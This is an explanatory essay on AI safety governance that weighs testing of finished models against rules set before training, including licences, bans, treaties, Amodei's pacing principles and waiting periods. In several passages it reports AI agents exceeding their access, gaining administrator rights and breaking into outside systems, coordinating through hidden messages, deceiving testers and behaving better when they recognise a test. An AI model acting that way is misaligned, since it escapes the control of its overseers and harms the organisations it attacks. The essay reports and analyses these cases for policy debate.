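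A thief could steal a model before its release, because its weights exist from the first copy saved during training. Withholding a model that fails its tests protects customers, but the model is still worth stealing. A thief could also run it without the monitors and filters that protect ordinary users. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of its models and isolates them more strictly. In July, its own agents gained administrator access to part of its network, which suggests that such measures were overdue.

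A model can also change after it has passed its tests. Developers give it new tools, train it further or build products on it, and the original tests may not cover the result. OpenAI (2026) amended its safety report on GPT-6 Astra several times in the month the model was released. One amendment corrected results from a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. Another, on 29 September, added information about "dots", agents that use GPT-6 Astra and run continuously. Updating the report was good practice, but a continuously running agent poses different risks from a model that answers one request at a time, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether dots needed a full new evaluation.

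Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes a good result less reassuring than it looks.

### The case for testing finished models

Defenders of this system answer most of these complaints well by pointing out that only a real model can provide some kinds of evidence. No scaling law would have predicted which two unknown flaws Astra found, or that GPT-6.1 Astra would be more deceptive than OpenAI could accept. OpenAI also hadn't planned for agents on separate tasks to organise themselves through hidden messages, and discovered this by running them. After the incident, it built a test that tempts a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did.

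A company can also release a model to a few users at first, much as drug trials expose a few volunteers. Anthropic initially offered Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. By June 2026 it was adding another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Faults that appear at this stage are fairly easy to fix, because the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw access within hours. Frequent releases also help, because each new model differs less from one that people have already used, which leaves the developer a smaller change to judge.

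This argument is strongest for the ordinary failures that make up most of a developer's work, such as a model deleting the wrong file or giving bad medical advice, because people can usually spot and correct them. The argument is weaker when a model is stolen or helps someone make a biological weapon, since withdrawing access would not undo either.

Repeated releases without a disaster can also make people too confident that the next one will be safe. Barkett and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because of faulty seals. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. By the last launch, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues see the same drift in AI companies, where people demand less evidence of safety after each release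 without a disaster. They chose three well-documented disasters as their cases, so they cannot tell how often such drift ends badly. But OpenAI's decision to let the tests continue in June, after agents had already misbehaved without doing visible harm, closely fits this pattern.

Their remedy is compatible with testing finished models. They want evidence of each new generation's safety that doesn't rely on how well earlier releases went, and they want outsiders to collect and publish some of it. They also want safety staff who can halt a release without the approval of managers under pressure to ship. OpenAI's perfect result on the temptation test shows why the amount of evidence matters. If Astra had resisted in all of 300 trials, the true rate of attempts could still be 1 per cent under the rule of three from drug testing. At that rate, a company that runs 100,000 tests should expect about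 1,000 attempts.

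## Proposals to set conditions on AI training

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that could begin only once the models existed. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want developers to meet conditions before a training run starts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law of this kind and delayed the training of the company's next model.

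### The argument for acting before a model exists

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a think tank in Brussels. In CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient. His examples come from the early years of chatbots, so readers can check his reasoning against later events.

Janků begins with dangers that appear only once a model is in use. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and people bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Outsiders can also change a model after its developer has tested it. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, for as little as $200.

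These examples support monitoring a model after release at least as well as they support earlier rules. If tests on a finished model miss a danger, a review of the model's plans will probably miss it too. Microsoft also curbed Bing's threats within days by limiting the length of conversations. Hidden dangers justify acting before training only if the harm could be too large to undo. In that case, the sensible response is to limit what anyone builds, because no evaluation would find the problem in time.

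A better reason to start evaluating early is that models can recognise tests. Janků warned that an advanced model might notice that it was being tested and hide its abilities. Models now do consider whether their situation is real. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model considered whether its target was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Testers can reduce the problem by examining copies saved early in training, when the model is still too weak to deceive them, and by studying how the developer trains it. This requires access during training, but it does not require the developer to get permission before training begins.

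The argument is most convincing about theft, because a thief can take a model's weights before testing of the finished model begins. Janků's example, Meta's LLaMA, fits only loosely, because Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers when somebody posted them online. The events of July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to part of its network, support him better. The obvious remedy is to require developers to prove, before they train a model, that they can protect it.

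Janků also blames competition. In 2018 one of Uber's driverless cars killed a pedestrian after engineers disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious compared with competitors' cars. Companies under this pressure would also be less thorough in an early evaluation, which is partly why he wants governments to cooperate on AI development.

He concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development. The weakness of requiring guarantees is that nobody can reliably forecast that a larger model will lack a particular dangerous ability. A California bill, SB 1047, raised this problem in 2024. Its first version required developers to determine, before training a large model, whether they could rule out hazardous abilities. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump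 White House, opposed the bill early on, partly because it required such judgements about models that nobody had trained.

Ball had a point, but the same bill contained a more practical idea. Before training, a developer that could not rule out the danger would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a testing plan. A company can show an inspector that it has done these things. The final version of the bill kept these requirements, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

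### Licences, bans and treaties

A developer could present its preparations as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms already write them. For a training run, the developer would state the abilities it expects the model to have, with a generous margin for error, explain how it will guard the weights, and name the test results that would make it stop. A regulator could make an accepted safety case the condition for a licence. The regulator would be approving the developer's precautions, because the model would not exist yet.

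Most American licensing proposals would apply later than this. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, recommended requiring developers of the most advanced systems to prove them suitable for release. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described by Biometric Update, would route approvals through the Department of Energy before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would let the federal government block models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

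In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute went further with the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed law by Hamza Chaudhry. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the testing requirement covers use as well as deployment, it could close the gap around internal deployment. But a model must exist before it can be tested, so only the ban could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

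Other proposals start from a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree.

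In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law banning artificial superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, their bill would also pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and set up a cabinet-level agency. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The models that broke into Hugging Face already have that ability, so part of the bill would apply to AI that exists now.

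Researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The threshold is low because the researchers expect that better methods will allow dangerous models to be trained with less computing power. Countries would also move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored sites.

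Anthropic circulated a much narrower bill in October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a judge in Washington prohibit a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. That standard could hardly be used to stop a training run, because a model that does not yet exist poses no imminent threat.

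| Proposal | What somebody must show | Who decides | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case for a licence | The developer has adequate security, monitoring and rules for stopping | A regulator | A large training run |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientists agree on safety, and the public approves | Not specified | Development of superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The developer meets federal rules still to be written; nothing would permit superintelligence | A new federal agency | Advanced AI development |
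| MIRI's draft treaty | Nothing would permit a large run while the ban lasts | An international coalition | Training above 10²⁴ operations |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | The model passes independent tests | Independent testers | Use or deployment |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government shows an imminent catastrophe | A judge | Release or use |

### Amodei's five principles

By September 2026, Amodei had moved some way towards the advocates of early rules. Quartz had summarised his earlier position as favouring narrow, evidence-based rules that buy time and warning that overreach would bring a backlash. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, he gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since the summer, and he feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like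 the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Waiting has value only if somebody learns something, so this is a good argument against halting training early. It is a weaker argument against building institutions early, because regulators need years to hire inspectors and governments need years to negotiate, and both could have started in 2023 without stopping any research.

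Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes five principles for legislation. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the first four at length, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the fifth.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
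2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that presented an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
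5. The government would slow progress by setting capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond one of them unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

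The fifth principle seems to have the same problem as SB 1047, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. A regulator could use the previous model's results instead. If the current model crossed a threshold for cyberattack ability, the company would have to improve its security before training a stronger one. The regulator would only have to assume that the next model will be at least as capable.

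Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei simply asserts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic hopes that its example will draw other companies into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz calls its version of the top "still woefully inadequate". He therefore sees little sense in Anthropic racing towards superintelligence to lead by example. However, he supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

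Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the first three principles but would go much further. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

### Anthropic's delays

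Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and will wait longer if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic was thus applying a version of Janků's argument about theft to itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without the delay, many of these issues might have remained when training began.

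As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the model may still help with safety and security work during this period. Reuters confirms that Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends. The report attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer wait.

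Lifland estimated the effect of these measures on two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
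| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain. They also all come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

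The waits achieve little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is almost as good. Suppose that a company finishes slightly better models all the time and that their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. After a wait of w days, the best model available for research has a time horizon that is

2^(−w/110)

of the newest model's. That is 92 per cent for a 14-day wait, 69 per cent for 60 days and 57 per cent for 90 days. The effect builds up, because slower research also delays the next model, which then has to wait in its turn.

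Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, even the longer wait would add only a few months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

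Besides delaying superintelligence, a waiting period lets testers examine a model before it starts work on its successor, and it gives the company practice at holding back its best tool. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly for this reason. But two weeks may also be too short for the testing. After OpenAI's staff first saw agents misbehaving in May 2026, the company took about eight weeks to understand the problem and begin stopping the tests.

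### The case against early rules

Opponents of early rules argue that legislators will regulate the wrong thing. A law has to define its subject, and the definition may soon be out of date. Laws on both sides of the Atlantic use the number of operations in a training run, because a developer knows it in advance and cannot easily dispute it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as the best model OpenAI then offered. DeepSeek had built it from a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and had read 14.8 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, pretraining took

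6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the EU's threshold. Much of R1's skill came from training after that stage.

The example counts against fixed thresholds but not against all early rules. Legislators can let an agency revise a threshold, as the NIH revised its rules on recombinant DNA every few months, or combine the threshold with test results and company size. But an agency with that much discretion can make arbitrary decisions, and Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent them. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

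Ball made a different objection to the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Scientists could hardly agree that such a system was safe without building one, so governments would probably have to authorise some institution to build it. That institution would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considered a danger in itself. Supporters of a ban can answer that scientists would study weaker systems first. But they have not explained what evidence from those systems would be enough, so a ban with this condition might become permanent.

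Ordinary licences raise a milder version of the same worry, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. His proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt until they caught up. A waiting period also sets back a leading company at least as much as its followers, so it is an unlikely way to hold them back.

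Rivalry with China is the objection that most divides people who agree about the danger. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies paused for six weeks while Chinese ones continued, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei therefore wants a modest slowdown and export controls on chips to preserve the lead. Lifland also assumes a short lead but concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, because it cannot slow down for years by itself. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The nuclear talks of 1946 failed despite a similar argument for cooperation, although today neither side would begin with a monopoly.

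Delay could also cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 6 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points,

even without counting future generations. Somebody who thinks the entire risk is smaller than that should oppose the delay. Somebody who puts the risk at several per cent should accept it if the extra year removes even a small part of the danger.

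wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, argues that the delay would not end after a year. On this view, recent progress depends on investment that keeps growing because investors expect it to, and a pause would frighten them away. If a pause led to 20 years without progress, the break-even reduction in risk in the calculation above would rise to about 1.5 percentage points. This is a serious argument against a long, complete halt. It has much less force against a wait of 60 days, during which companies could go on selling their existing models.

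Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has warned that safety advocates who push too hard may provoke a backlash. Voters do not see the harm that a rule prevents, while the companies it restrains can point to its costs. The same imbalance delayed action on CFCs. But waiting for a disaster is a poor political strategy if the disaster cannot be undone, and legislators frightened by one may rush into worse rules.

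### Acting without an observed disaster

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They argued that governments can use evidence from experiments, simulations and the history of other technologies, as well as from harms people have already observed. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

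The example is accurate, but it makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Frisch and Peierls could calculate a bomb's effects from physics, but no comparable theory lets anyone predict what a new model will do. The history of tobacco, which the California experts also studied, is a closer match. Tobacco companies had evidence of harm and kept it from the public, so better disclosure would have allowed earlier action.

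The experts therefore made modest recommendations: public information about safety practices, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. These measures make sense whether the danger turns out to be large or small, because they produce evidence for later decisions. The legal scholar Daniel Ho, quoted by Biometric Update, also wants lawmakers to combine early checks with incident reports, since testing before deployment cannot find every risk.

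By late 2026, supporters of conditions on training could cite that year's break-ins as well as predictions. The break-ins justify requiring better containment and security before the next training run, but they do not show that superintelligence would kill everyone, so the case for a ban still depends on a prediction.

### Checking that developers comply

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check, because frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A 2024 Senate bill summarised by Senator Hassan's office would have required the most advanced data centres to report their owners and locations. Inspectors could compare such reports with chip sales and power use. Checking gets harder as the threshold falls, and a limit like MIRI's would require governments to track quite small groups of chips.

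A regulator could also set a minimum pretraining loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore respect the minimum and still make its models much more capable. Inspectors would also have to make sure every company measured its loss on the same text.

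*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer use each saved copy of a model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. To make the waiting period enforceable, the developer would file a hash of each copy with an auditor, which would establish when the period began. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The auditor could therefore confirm later that the model in use was the registered one, without ever holding the weights.

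A hash cannot reveal a copy that the developer never registered. To find one, someone would need to see the company's computing records and talk to its staff, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. METR's evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. A legal right of access would make it harder for a company to remove evaluators who found something embarrassing.

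An international agreement would need similar access in countries that distrust one another. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities or accept monitoring devices on the chips. These devices would have to record how the chips were used without revealing the models.
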